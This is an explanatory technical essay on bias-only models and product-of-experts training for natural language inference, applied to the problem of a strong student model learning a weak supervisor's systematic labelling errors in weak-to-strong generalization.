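# Bias-Only Models and Product-of-Experts Training for a Supervisor's Systematic Errors

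## Systematic errors and random errors in a supervisor's labels

A bias-only model is an auxiliary model that helps keep a classifier from learning an unwanted pattern in its training data. It learns the pattern, is used alongside the classifier during training, and is then discarded. Researchers developed the technique for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, because the standard datasets contained accidental clues to the right answer. The technique may also help when the labels themselves are systematically wrong.

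That problem can arise whenever a capable model, called the strong student, learns from the imperfect labels of a less capable person or model, called the weak supervisor. Developers already train chat assistants in roughly this way. Human raters compare answers, a reward model learns to predict the raters' preferences, and the assistant learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If the raters repeatedly make the same mistake, the training data contains that mistake along with their correct judgments.

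Raters who mark chatbot answers as "correct" or "incorrect" without looking everything up may tend to accept answers that sound confident. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) found a similar pattern in crowdworkers. The researchers instructed language models to answer either assertively or cautiously and asked crowdworkers to flag factual errors. The crowdworkers flagged errors in 2.2% of the assertive answers, while the researchers' careful check of a sample found errors in 24.6%. For cautious answers, the figures were 7.1% and 12.5%. The sample was small (300 answers spread over several styles), so the percentages are rough, but the gap between the crowdworkers' and researchers' error rates was about 22 points for assertive answers and about 5 for cautious ones.

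### Class probabilities, logits and cross-entropy

A classifier computes a score for each class, called a logit, which can be any real number. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities that sum to one by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities, so with two classes a single number is enough. This number is the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of one of the classes. A probability of 0.5 corresponds to log-odds of 0, 0.9 to about 2.2, and 0.3 to about −0.85.

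Training adjusts the model to reduce a loss, usually the cross-entropy loss, which for one example is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the label in the data. Suppose the student gives "correct" a probability of 0.3 for a confident but false answer that the rater has marked "correct". The loss is −log 0.3, or 1.20; with the label "incorrect" it would have been −log 0.7, or 0.36. The slope of the loss with respect to the logit is the prediction minus the label, as *Softmax Regression*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, derives. Here the slope is 0.3 − 1 = −0.7, so a training step pushes the logit up, towards the rater's mistake.

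Over many similar examples, the student's expected loss is lowest when the probability it gives a label matches how often the rater assigns that label. If the rater marks 80% of confident false answers as correct, the student minimises its loss by giving such answers a 0.8 probability of being correct, because the loss depends only on the rater's labels and not on whether the answers are true.

### The weak-to-strong experiment

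Most later work uses the setup from OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023). The paper concerns a future in which people supervise models whose work they cannot check, such as a million lines of complicated code. Nobody can run that experiment yet, so a small language model stands in for the human supervisor.

They fine-tuned a small pretrained model by continuing its training on a narrower dataset of correct labels for some task. This model, the weak supervisor, then labelled examples it had not trained on. They fine-tuned a larger model on those labels to get the strong student. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the larger model on correct labels, which gave a ceiling for the student's performance. The models were pretrained versions from the GPT-4 family and spanned seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute. On the language tasks, the supervisor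 trained on half of each dataset and labelled the other half with class probabilities rather than single classes.

The measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

In a side experiment on image classification, the supervisor, an older image classifier called AlexNet, had an accuracy of 56.6%. The student, a simple classifier on top of a vision model that had learned without labels, reached 60.7% with AlexNet's labels and 63.7% with correct ones, so its PGR is 4.1 / 7.1, or 0.58. A larger vision model reached 64.2% with AlexNet's labels and 74.9% with correct ones, a PGR of only 0.42, although it was the more accurate student. PGR therefore reflects how much the bad labels lower a given student's accuracy, and it is a poor guide to which student is better. A student that copies its supervisor perfectly, including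 its errors, gets a PGR of exactly 0, as the open research group EleutherAI points out in its replication. A student that does worse than its supervisor gets a negative PGR.

Plain fine-tuning on the weak labels, with no correction of any kind, gave quite different results in the three main settings:

- On 22 language datasets, covering such things as ethics, commonsense reasoning and sentiment, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors. The largest students often recovered more than half.
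- On chess puzzles, where the model had to find the best move, PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors and could exceed 0.4 when supervisor and student were close in size. For a given supervisor, it fell as the student grew.
- On reward modelling, with the comparison data behind ChatGPT, students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%.

The reward-modelling experiment used human raters' preferences as its "correct" labels, so it measured how well a student recovers human judgement from a small model's imitation of it. Any preference the raters had for confident answers therefore counted as correct.

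Students picked up some of their supervisors' mistakes. They often agreed with the supervisor at a higher rate than the supervisor was right, which is possible only if they shared some of its errors. When the supervisor was much smaller than the student, accuracy on the true labels tended to rise early in training and then fall, sometimes well before the student had gone through the data once. On the language tasks, stopping at the best point would have added about 15 percentage points of PGR over training to the end, but finding that point requires correct labels.

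These figures date from 2023. EleutherAI later found a positive PGR on 21 language datasets with openly available models. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on chat preference data and reached a PGR of at most 0.23. Nine Claude agents on the same problem reached 0.97 in five more days. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the agents' best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, but a trial with Claude Sonnet 4 on the company's production infrastructure brought no significant improvement. So a method can nearly close the gap for a particular pair of small models and a particular dataset, but these results don't show that any method does so generally.

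### When an error counts as systematic

A supervisor's error is systematic if the student can predict it from the input, and random if nothing in the input predicts it. Accuracy alone does not distinguish the two, and a small calculation shows how much the difference matters.

Suppose two raters each label 1,000 answers. Half the answers are confident and half are cautious, and half of each kind are true, which makes four groups of 250. One rater is careless. She knows which answers are true but hits the wrong button at random one time in five, and so makes 200 errors. The other is credulous. He errs only on confident false answers, marking 200 of those 250 as correct, so both raters are 80% accurate.

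Suppose a student can recognise all four groups and has plenty of training data. Trained on the careless rater's labels, it learns to give false answers a 0.2 probability of being correct. It then picks the likelier label, "incorrect", and is right every time, so with a ceiling of 100% its PGR is 1. Trained on the credulous rater's labels, it learns to give confident false answers a 0.8 probability of being correct. It follows the majority and labels all 250 of them "correct", including the 50 that the rater caught. Its accuracy is 75%, below the rater's own, and its PGR is −0.25.

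In this idealised case, if the student can tell a group of inputs apart from the rest, its verdicts for that group flip only when more than half of the group's labels are wrong. Below that threshold, wrong labels only make the student less confident. The threshold is less sharp when data is limited or the student cannot separate the groups cleanly.

In the standard terms of research on noisy labels, noise is instance-independent if the chance of a wrong label depends at most on the true label, and instance-dependent if it also depends on the input (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020, *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks*). For example, a labeller who confuses dogs with cats more often than with fish produces instance-independent noise if this happens regardless of what the picture looks like, and instance-dependent noise if it happens mainly in dark pictures. The supervisor's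 error channel is the probability that the supervisor gives each label, conditional on the true label and possibly on the input. Most of the methods that Song and colleagues surveyed assumed that this channel does not depend on the input, because input-dependent noise is hard to model. Burns and colleagues describe the errors in their weak labels as instance-dependent and much harder to deal with than uniform noise.

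How predictable a supervisor's errors are also depends on the student. A student that cannot detect tone cannot learn that the credulous rater accepts confident answers, so the rater's errors look more like noise to it. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove a precise version of this for linear students with squared-error loss. In their main case, the student inherits all of the supervisor's error that it can represent and filters out the rest. Its own error is the inherited part plus whatever error it would have made with perfect labels. They construct two situations that differ only in whether the student can represent the larger component of the supervisor's error. The supervisor's average squared error is 5 in both, but the student's is 6 when it can represent that component and 3 when it cannot. Fine-tuning a whole language model is not linear, so the theorem does not apply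 to it directly.

### A test with linear probes

Burns and colleagues ran an experiment that closely fits the definition, because they could control which errors the student was able to reproduce. They passed SciQ, a dataset of science questions, through a mid-sized language model and recorded its internal activations as a long list of numerical features for each question. They then trained linear probes, simple classifiers that compute a weighted sum of these features. Each weak supervisor was a probe with access to only the first *k* features. The student had those features and more, so it could copy the supervisor exactly by giving the extra features a weight of zero. The supervisors trained on 10,000 examples and assigned hard labels to another 13,000.

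With these labels the student did not substantially improve on its supervisor. It agreed with the supervisor far more often than the supervisor was right, so it was learning the errors. (Agreement stayed short of 100%, probably because the data were finite and the training included a mild penalty on large weights.)

The researchers then replaced the supervisor's labels with correct ones and flipped these at random until they were only as accurate as the supervisor's. The student trained on these labels reached an accuracy well above theirs. No feature predicted which labels had been flipped, and with enough examples the errors averaged out.

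The last variant used a supervisor with 300 features and added random flips to its labels. The student, which had all the features, came close to the accuracy the supervisor had before the flips. I find this the most telling of the three variants because the labels contained both kinds of error, and the student removed the random errors but kept the systematic ones.

The same group found a similar pattern with fine-tuned language models, which adds to the limited evidence from one dataset and a linear student. They built several sets of labels with identical error rates, for example by flipping labels at random or on the longest prompts, and the students' results varied widely. Students learned the error on long prompts much faster than the errors of a real weak model. When labels were flipped at random, students' accuracy often kept improving throughout training. In an extreme case, the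 researchers added a sentence to every prompt stating the weak supervisor's verdict, which made copying trivial, and average PGR dropped from around 0.2 to 0.002. Human errors may be easier for language models to copy than a small model's errors, because language models learn from huge amounts of human writing and get good at predicting what people will say.

### Absorbing the error in a second model

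If the student can predict an error from the input, another model can too, and product-of-experts training relies on this. The designer builds a second model that can use only the cue behind the error, which for the credulous rater is the tone of the answer. This bias-only model learns how the rater's labels depend on tone. The student, now called the main model, trains on the same labels, but the loss applies to the two models' combined prediction. Where tone accounts for a label, the main model has little to gain from learning about tone, so most of its training signal comes from what tone doesn't explain, which is ideally whether the answer is true. After training, the designer discards the bias-only model and keeps the main model, which didn't have to learn the rater's preference for confident answers. This assumes that someone could identify tone as the cause of the error, or had some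 other way to build a model that captures the error and little else. How much a designer must know beforehand is the central question about the method.

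## What a bias-only model is and how one is built

In natural language inference, a model is given two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and classifies whether the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). The two main training sets are SNLI, with about 550,000 pairs built on photo captions, and MNLI, with about 393,000 pairs from sources including fiction, letters and telephone speech. For both, researchers showed crowd workers a premise and asked them to write one hypothesis for each label.

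The workers fell into habits. SNLI's instructions paired a premise about two dogs running through a field with the sample hypotheses "There are animals outdoors" (entailment), "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" (neutral) and "The pets are sitting on a couch" (contradiction). In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) found similar patterns across the dataset, which they called annotation artifacts. General words such as "animal" and "outdoors" pointed to entailment, added purposes and causes pointed to neutral, and words such as "nobody" and "sleeping" pointed to contradiction. Neutral hypotheses also tended to be longer.

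To measure them, they trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. Without the premises, it could not do the task as intended, yet it reached 67.0% on SNLI and 53.9% on MNLI, compared with about 35% from always guessing the most common label.

In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran a similar test on ten datasets. Their hypothesis-only model did better on six of them than always guessing the most common label. They also counted 52 occurrences of "Nobody" in SNLI, all in contradictions. But a high score without the premise doesn't always come from an artifact. On a dataset about the roles people and things play in an event, the hypothesis-only model scored 86.6%, above the best published result of 80.6%. Its correct answers included that some experts were sentient and that a campaign was not, which is knowledge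 about the world.

Annotation artifacts also differ from a supervisor's mistakes in that, as Gururangan and colleagues note, they don't make any individual label wrong. The sample contains too many examples of certain kinds.

### HANS and the word-overlap heuristics

Some cues lie in the relation between the two sentences, so a hypothesis-only model cannot detect them. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models were predicting entailment whenever the hypothesis reused the premise's words. They built a test set called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) around three versions of this shortcut. The table's last column counts the MNLI training pairs that agree and disagree with each version, and each row's counts include those of the rows below it.

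| Heuristic | The premise supposedly entails | Pair where it fails | MNLI pairs for / against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | any hypothesis made from its words | The doctor was paid by the actor. → The doctor paid the actor. | 2,158 / 261 |
| Subsequence | any unbroken run of its words | The doctor near the actor danced. → The actor danced. | 1,274 / 72 |
| Constituent | any complete phrase in its grammatical structure | If the artist slept, the actor ran. → The artist slept. | 1,004 / 58 |

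For each heuristic, the researchers wrote five sentence templates where it gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. They generated 1,000 pairs from each template, 30,000 in total. They chose the vocabulary to avoid implausible hypotheses, such as a book reading a student, which a model could reject for that reason alone. HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

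Four models trained on MNLI got nearly all the entailment pairs in HANS right, but most of their scores on the non-entailment pairs were below 10%. One of the four was BERT, a pretrained language model that most of the work below also uses. It scored 0% on pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". On a sample of HANS, crowd workers averaged 76%, with about the same accuracy on both labels, and three linguists averaged 97%.

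Other tests had shown that BERT can tell subjects from objects, so McCoy and colleagues mainly blamed the training data. The lexical overlap heuristic is right for 89% of the MNLI pairs it applies to. Of the 261 exceptions, 133 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, and a model can handle those with a second shortcut.

### Restricting the input

A bias-only model makes such a shortcut explicit. *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (He, Zha and Wang, 2019) uses b(x) for the unwanted features of an input x. The bias-only model estimates p(y | b(x)), the probability of label y given only those features.

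Under this definition, the features themselves are harmless. A model needs to understand the word "not", but the word's association with contradiction is specific to the dataset. For the credulous rater in the earlier example, b(x) is the tone of the answer.

The simplest way to build a bias-only model is to hide part of the input from it. He et al. fine-tuned BERT on hypotheses alone and got 61.8% accuracy on SNLI and 52.5% on MNLI. The designer has to know roughly which part of the input contains the cue, but not what the cue is. In one experiment, the researchers added a word to the start of each SNLI hypothesis. The word usually indicated the label in training but was random in the test. Their bias-only model received the whole hypothesis, with nothing marking the extra word. As the word became more reliable in training, the main model's test accuracy fell by at most about 5 points, compared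 with about 20 under ordinary training.

Models that see only the hypothesis can still differ in how much they learn. On MNLI's second evaluation set, which draws on different sources from the training data, Gururangan and colleagues' simple classifier scored 52.3% and Poliak and colleagues' neural network scored 55.2%. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference*, reached 60.4% with RoBERTa, a stronger pretrained model. A stronger model may detect more artifacts, but it may also contain more information about which statements are usually true.

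### Restricting the features

A designer who can name the cue more exactly can compute it and give the bias-only model little else. He and colleagues' handcrafted model used:

- the words that the hypothesis shares with the premise, and those it doesn't
- the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words in the two sentences
- whether "not" or "n't" appears
- the difference in length, divided by the total length

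The model adds up numerical representations of the words in each group, so their order disappears. It therefore computes the same features whether "The doctor visited the lawyer" is followed by "The lawyer visited the doctor" or by a copy of itself. It scored 65.4% on MNLI and identified none of the non-entailment pairs in HANS. A model of word overlap should fail this way. The hypothesis-only model did much better on the same pairs, which means it had not captured the overlap cue.

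A model can still learn much of the task from restricted features. The third bias-only model built by He and colleagues used the words of both sentences without their order and reached 81.2% on SNLI. One of the main models they wanted to debias scored only 85.3% with ordinary training. Words without their order still narrow down what a sentence can mean, so much of that 81.2% probably reflects real inference. By contrast, a model that Liu and colleagues gave only sentence lengths could learn very little of either the bias or the task, and it scored 41.3% on MNLI, about 6 points above always guessing the most common label.

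Both kinds of restriction require someone to identify the cue, or at least the part of the input that contains it. Any cue they miss stays in the main model. In Liu and colleagues' tests, a product of experts aimed at word overlap improved accuracy on HANS but lowered it from 73.9% to 70.1% on a set designed to counter cues in the hypothesis.

### Restricting the data or the capacity

When the bias is unknown, researchers give the bias-only model the full input and limit how much it can learn. They don't have to name the cue, but they must assume that a model learns the cue earlier and more easily than the task.

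In *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) tested the assumption by adding a number to the hypothesis in 30% of MNLI's training pairs. The number encoded the correct label in 60% to 90% of these pairs, depending on the run. Early in training, before it had learned much about inference, BERT relied on the number, scoring about 100% on test pairs with the right number and almost 0% on pairs with a wrong one.

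They then built what they call a shallow model by training a copy of the main model for three passes over 2,000 random MNLI examples. It predicted labels for the rest of the training data. To check what such models learn, they trained ten on different random samples and split MNLI's evaluation data according to whether a simple overlap model got each pair right. The shallow models scored 79–85% on the pairs that the overlap model got right and 56–59% on those it got wrong. A model that relied only on overlap would have scored close to zero on the second group, so the shallow models had also learned other cues, or some of the task itself.

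Another way to build a bias-only model is to limit its size instead of its data. In *Learning from others' mistakes*, Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020) trained a version of BERT with 4 million parameters on all of MNLI. Their main model had 110 million. The small model reached 67% accuracy, compared with 84% for the main model. On HANS, the small model got 99.8% of the entailment pairs right but only 0.4% of the rest, so it had learned the overlap heuristic without anyone specifying it.

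The researchers also sorted 1,000 training examples that the small model got wrong with high confidence. It had predicted contradiction for 46% of them, and almost all of those had a negation in the hypothesis. In one pair, the premise describes Jon standing in silence and the hypothesis is "Jon didn't say anything". The label is entailment, but the small model predicted contradiction. It wrongly predicted entailment for another 51%, mostly pairs whose premise and hypothesis shared at least five words. While reading the errors, the researchers noticed that words such as "dull" and "boring" also seemed to trigger predictions of contradiction, a cue they had not set out to check. A weak model's errors can therefore help a designer identify new cues.

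*Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles* (Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, 2020) trains the small model together with a larger one instead of separately. Each model's last layer predicts the label as well as it can from that model's own features, and training then multiplies the two predictions. If both models use the same clue, the product counts it twice and the loss rises, which pushes the clue out of one of them. A small extra loss on the smaller model's own predictions encourages simple clues to end up in that model, while only the larger model can represent complicated ones. With two models of equal size, the result was often worse than with no debiasing.

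Another approach changes the loss used to train the biased model. Learning from Failure, a 2020 method by Nam and colleagues, uses generalised cross-entropy, (1 − p^q)/q, where p is the probability the model assigns to the example's label and q is a constant between 0 and 1. *Improving Bias Mitigation through Bias Experts in Natural Language Understanding* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2023) draws on this method. The gradient of the loss is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by p^q. With q = 0.7, an example whose label the model predicts with a probability of 0.9 gets a weight of 0.93, and one with a probability of 0.3 gets 0.43. Training therefore concentrates on the examples that were easy for the model at the start.

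Jeon and colleagues added a binary classifier for each label, for example "entailment or not", and called these classifiers bias experts. They argued that softmax makes the labels compete, so evidence against two of them raises the probability of the third. A neutral pair with no overlap and no negation can then look easy, although it contains no cue for "neutral". Training gives each binary classifier more weight on pairs in its own class that were easy for an ordinary small model, and on pairs in other classes that were hard for that model. On MNLI, these classifiers were more confident than Sanh and colleagues' small model where the bias gave the right answer, and less confident where it didn't. With only two labels, such as "correct" and "incorrect", one-versus-rest training changes nothing and only the weighting can help.

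### When part of the task is easy

The assumption behind all these weak models fails when part of the real task is also easy. For example, inferring that a dog is an animal is both simple and valid. Gururangan and colleagues warn that removing easy examples from a training set could stop a model from learning such facts. A weak model that learns them has a similar effect, because it leaves the main model with little training signal for learning them.

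Clark and colleagues give an example from visual question answering, where a model answers questions about images. When a question begins with "How many", guessing "2" is a bias because the answer should depend on the image, but knowing that the answer must be a number is not. Both patterns are simple and depend on the same two words, so the smaller model is likely to learn both. They therefore keep the smaller model after training, but use it only to rule out answers to which it assigns extremely low probability. The larger model chooses among the rest. This works when the easy part of the task eliminates answers, but not when it helps to choose between plausible ones.

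Sanh and colleagues showed an extreme case of this by making the weak model larger. With a weak model of 41.4 million parameters, the main model got 97% of HANS's non-entailment pairs right but only 3% of the entailment pairs. It scored 28% on MNLI itself, below the 33% expected from random guessing. The weak model had learned so much of the task that the main model learned to contradict its predictions.

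Clark and colleagues had similar trouble when they trained their smaller models alone, froze them, and then trained the larger models in combination with them. The results were always poor and sometimes close to chance. These smaller models had up to half as many parameters as the larger ones, a far higher proportion than Sanh and colleagues' 4-million-parameter model had. Limiting a model's capacity therefore doesn't guarantee that it learns only the bias. The model needs enough capacity to learn the cue but too little to learn the task, and finding that point takes some knowledge of both. Utama and colleagues chose their limit without using the challenge sets, by aiming for an accuracy of 60–70% on unseen training examples, but that range may not suit another dataset.

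### Why calibration matters

A bias-only model is calibrated if its probabilities match the frequencies in the labels. If it gives each of a set of answers a 0.9 probability of being labeled "correct", 90% of them should have that label. Calibration matters because a product of experts adds the two models' log-odds, so the size of the bias-only model's probability affects what the main model learns.

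Suppose the credulous rater, who marks 200 of 250 confident false answers as correct, also wrongly rejects 5 of the 250 confident true ones. He then marks 445 of the 500 confident answers as correct, and a calibrated tone-only model gives each of them a probability of 0.89, or log-odds of 2.09. With enough data and a main model that can recognise every group, the combined prediction will match the rater's rates, which are 0.8 for confident false answers and 0.98 for confident true ones. The main model has to supply the difference:

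- confident false answers: 1.39 − 2.09 = −0.70, a probability of 0.33
- confident true answers: 3.89 − 2.09 = 1.80, a probability of 0.86

Used alone, the main model now rejects the false answers and accepts the true ones, even though the rater accepted most of both. It accepts a group of answers when the rater's acceptance rate for that group is above the bias-only model's probability, rather than above one half as in ordinary training.

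In this example, the main model gives the right verdicts if the tone-only model outputs any probability between 0.8 and 0.98. If the tone-only model is underconfident and outputs 0.7, the main model gives confident false answers a 0.63 probability of being correct and keeps the rater's error. If it is overconfident and outputs 0.99, the main model's probability for confident true answers falls to 0.33. The main model then rejects every confident answer, true or false, which is the opposite of the rater's bias.

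Utama and colleagues first trained the shallow model only briefly, which left it underconfident. It gave most of its predicted labels a probability of about 0.4, barely above the 0.33 of a uniform guess among three labels, so it would hardly affect the product. They therefore trained it for longer on fewer examples, until more than 90% of its predictions had a probability above 0.9. The model was then heavily overconfident, since it was right only 60–70% of the time.

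That helped to identify biased examples, but it also left the main model with less to learn from. To compensate, they raised the shallow model's probabilities to a power that fell from 1 to 0.8 during training, and renormalised them. With two labels, this multiplies the log-odds by that power, so at a power of 0.8 a probability of 0.95 becomes about 0.91.

A tone-only model is meant to predict the rater's behaviour, so it can be calibrated on a held-out set of the rater's own labels, without any trusted labels.

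### Bias-only models and imitations of the labeller

Calibration cannot show whether a model has captured only the error. Suppose the auxiliary model in the last example could recognise both tone and whether an answer is true. If it were perfectly calibrated, it would give confident false answers 0.8 and confident true ones 0.98, matching the rater's rates. The main model would then have to supply log-odds of 0 for every group, and would learn nothing about which answers are true. He and colleagues describe the same limit for a cue that reveals every training label. In that case, the bias-only model predicts perfectly and the main model receives no gradient.

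A full imitation of the labeller is therefore useless as a bias-only model, however accurate it is. A bias-only model has to reproduce the labeller's errors without reproducing the knowledge behind the correct labels. Sanh and colleagues compare their method to distillation, in which a student learns to copy a frozen teacher, but their main model learns from the cases the frozen model gets wrong. The dataset's correct labels show which cases those are.

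When the labels come from a weak supervisor, the tone-only model can seem right about a false answer, because it predicts that the rater will accept a confident answer and he does. The evidence against the cue has to come from the confident answers that the rater rejected. In the example there are 55 of these, and the rater was wrong to reject 5 of them.

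## Product of experts, residual fitting and learned-mixin

Training a main model with a bias-only model requires a rule for combining the two models' predictions. The usual rule is to multiply their probabilities for each label and rescale the products so that they sum to one. Hinton (2002), in *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence*, called a model built this way a product of experts.

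Hinton developed products of experts to model data such as images and sentences, not to deal with bias. Each expert could enforce one constraint. For sentences, one expert might ensure that the tenses agree and another that singular and plural forms agree. Unlike an average, a product can be more sharply peaked than any of its experts, because a low probability from any one expert is enough to rule an option out.

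Rescaling was the hard part of Hinton's work because it requires a sum over every possible image or sentence. A classifier sums only over its labels, and natural language inference has three, so the sum is easy to compute.

Let B(k) be the probability that the bias-only model gives to label k, and M(k) the main model's probability. The combined prediction is

C(k) = B(k) · M(k) / Σ B(j) · M(j)

where the sum runs over all labels j. Suppose a hypothesis contains the word "nobody", so a hypothesis-only model strongly favours contradiction, while the main model is still unsure:

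| | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias-only model, B | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| Main model, M | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| B × M | 0.015 | 0.045 | 0.320 |
| Combined prediction, C | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.84 |

The third row adds up to 0.38, and dividing by that gives the last row.

### Where the product comes from

Multiplying is the right rule if one assumption holds. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, derive it by splitting the input x into the cue c and the rest of the evidence r. Bayes' rule, with r held fixed, gives

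p(y | c, r) ∝ p(y | r) · p(c | y, r)

The sign ∝ means that the two sides differ only by a factor that is the same for every label, which the rescaling removes. Now assume that the cue and the rest are independent given the label. In other words, for someone who already knows the label, r is no help in predicting c. Then p(c | y, r) is just p(c | y). A second use of Bayes' rule turns this into p(y | c) · p(c) / p(y), and p(c) drops out because it doesn't depend on the label. The result is

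p(y | x) ∝ p(y | c) · p(y | r) / p(y)

The left side is how often each label occurs in the training data for inputs like x. The bias-only model estimates p(y | c). We usually can't train a model of p(y | r) directly, because removing the cue would damage the input. For example, deleting "not" from a sentence changes its meaning. So the main model sees the whole input, and training fits the product of the two models to the labels. If the bias-only model is accurate, the main model is left to learn p(y | r) / p(y).

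Dividing by p(y) keeps the product from counting label frequency twice, since p(y | c) and p(y | r) both reflect how common each label is. Clark and colleagues left out this division. This made no difference on MNLI, whose three labels are about equally common, and in visual question answering they wanted to remove the influence of common answers anyway. In their later work on mixed-capacity ensembles, they kept the label frequencies as a separate factor and added them back to the main model's predictions at test time.

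Adding the label frequencies back can do harm when the supervisor is mistaken, because his errors distort those frequencies too. In the example used to explain calibration, the credulous rater accepts 445 of 500 confident answers and 250 of 500 cautious ones. His leniency raises the share of "correct" labels to 69.5%, which is log-odds of 0.82, although only half of the answers are true. The main model alone gives confident false answers log-odds of −0.70 and rejects them. Adding 0.82 raises this to 0.12, a probability of 0.53, so the model accepts them as the rater did.

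### The loss and its gradient

Training minimises the cross-entropy of the combined prediction. For an example with label y, this is

−log C(y) = −log M(y) + log Σ B(k) · M(k) − log B(y)

The first term on the right is the main model's ordinary cross-entropy loss. The second is large when the two models put their probability on the same labels, so it pushes the main model away from the bias-only model's predictions. He et al. describe it as a regulariser, an extra term that discourages unwanted solutions. The third term doesn't involve the main model, so it has no effect on that model's training.

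The slope of the loss with respect to the logit for label k is still a probability minus the label, but the combined probability C(k) replaces the main model's own. The slope is C(k) − 1 if k is the label in the data and C(k) if it isn't.

If the "nobody" pair is labeled contradiction, ordinary training would push up the main model's contradiction logit with a gradient of size 0.60, from 0.40 − 1. The product reduces this to 0.16 because the bias-only model already gives contradiction a high probability. If the label is entailment, the gradient on the entailment logit grows from 0.70 to 0.96, and the downward push on the contradiction logit grows from 0.40 to 0.84. The main model therefore learns little from pairs where the cue works and a lot from pairs where it fails. If the bias-only model gave each label a probability of one third, C would equal M and training would be ordinary.

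The main model stops changing, on average, when the combined prediction matches the label frequencies in the data. *Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2021) points out that this happens when M(k) is proportional to p(k | x) / B(k). If an input contains no useful evidence beyond the cue, p(k | x) equals B(k), and the main model gives every label the same probability. This formula holds even if the cue and the rest of the input are dependent. The independence assumption only affects whether the result of dividing by B is useful.

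### Residual fitting

DRiFt (Debias by Residual Fitting), a method from He and colleagues, reaches the same objective by another route. They first train a biased classifier on limited features and freeze it. They then add its logits to the main model's logits and train the main model on the cross-entropy of the sum.

Softmax exponentiates the logits, so adding two models' logits multiplies their probabilities, up to a constant for each example that normalization cancels. DRiFt is therefore a product of experts with a frozen bias-only model. The word "residual" refers to the logits. The labels stay the same, and the main model learns the logits needed to fit the data minus those the biased classifier already supplies.

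During this training, the bias-only model makes a prediction for every training example, but the optimiser updates only the main model. He and colleagues found that the main model converged slowly, so they trained BERT for 8 passes over the data instead of 4. At test time they use the main model alone, which is essential because the combined model fits the training labels, including any errors in them.

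In later work, Jeon and colleagues, following Sanh and colleagues, add the main model's ordinary cross-entropy to the loss with a weight of 0.3. This keeps some direct training signal on every example but also brings back some of the bias. With the credulous rater's labels and a calibrated tone-only model, the extra term would raise the main model's probability for confident false answers from 0.33 to 0.50, so it would favor neither accepting nor rejecting them.

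### When the cue and the rest are dependent

Clark and colleagues built a dataset to violate the independence assumption. They added a token for one of the three labels to the start of each MNLI hypothesis, and a token at the end that showed whether the first was reliable. In 80% of the training pairs, the first token matched the correct label 90% of the time and the last token was "0". In the rest, the first token was random and the last token was "1".

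The bias-only model saw only the first token, so its prediction was the same whatever the last token was. Across the training set, the first token indicates the right label about 79% of the time, so a calibrated bias-only model gives that label a probability of 0.79. This is far too high for pairs ending in "1". The main model could see the last token, and it reduced the training loss by cancelling the bias-only model's prediction on those pairs.

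The main model kept cancelling the cue after the bias-only model was removed, which left it biased against the cue on pairs ending in "1". It gave the indicated label an average probability of 22.5% on those pairs, although a random token should leave it at 33%. On pairs ending in "0", the same arithmetic has the opposite effect. The token is right 90% of the time and the bias-only model accounts for only 79%, so training rewards the main model for learning the rest of the cue.

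The product of experts still helped considerably when its assumption failed. It reached 71.9% accuracy on a test set with random tokens, compared with 63.2% for ordinary training and 78.9% for training on data with random tokens.

The credulous rater also violates the assumption. Of the 445 confident answers he accepts, 200 are false, while all 250 of the cautious answers he accepts are true. So tone and truth are related among answers with the same label. This is typical of a supervisor who is fooled by false answers but judges true ones correctly. The main model's verdicts are still correct in that example, but only because the tone-only model's probability happens to fall within the range that allows this.

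### Learned-mixin

To deal with cues that are reliable on some inputs and useless on others, Clark and colleagues let the main model adjust the strength of the bias-only model for each example. They call this learned-mixin:

C(k) ∝ M(k) · B(k)^g(x)

The exponent g(x) is a gate. With a gate of 1, the formula is the ordinary product, and with a gate of 0, the bias-only model has no effect. To compute the gate, the method takes a weighted sum of the values in the main model's last hidden layer and applies the softplus function, log(1 + e^z). Softplus keeps the gate positive, since a negative gate would reverse the bias-only model's predictions. The weights in the sum are learned along with the main model, and the method discards both the gate and the bias-only model at test time.

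On the dataset with two tokens, the gate worked as intended, averaging 0.00 when the first token was random and 1.91 when it was reliable. The main model predicted the indicated label on 34.5% of the pairs with random tokens, close to the ideal 33%, and its test accuracy rose to 75.8%.

In visual question answering, the gate's value had a correlation of 0.77 with the bias-only model's expected accuracy. For questions beginning "Is this a", the bias-only model ranked "No" highest. The gate was 4.65 for "Is this a black bear?", where "No" was correct, and 0.00 for "Is this a photo or painting?", where "No" makes no sense.

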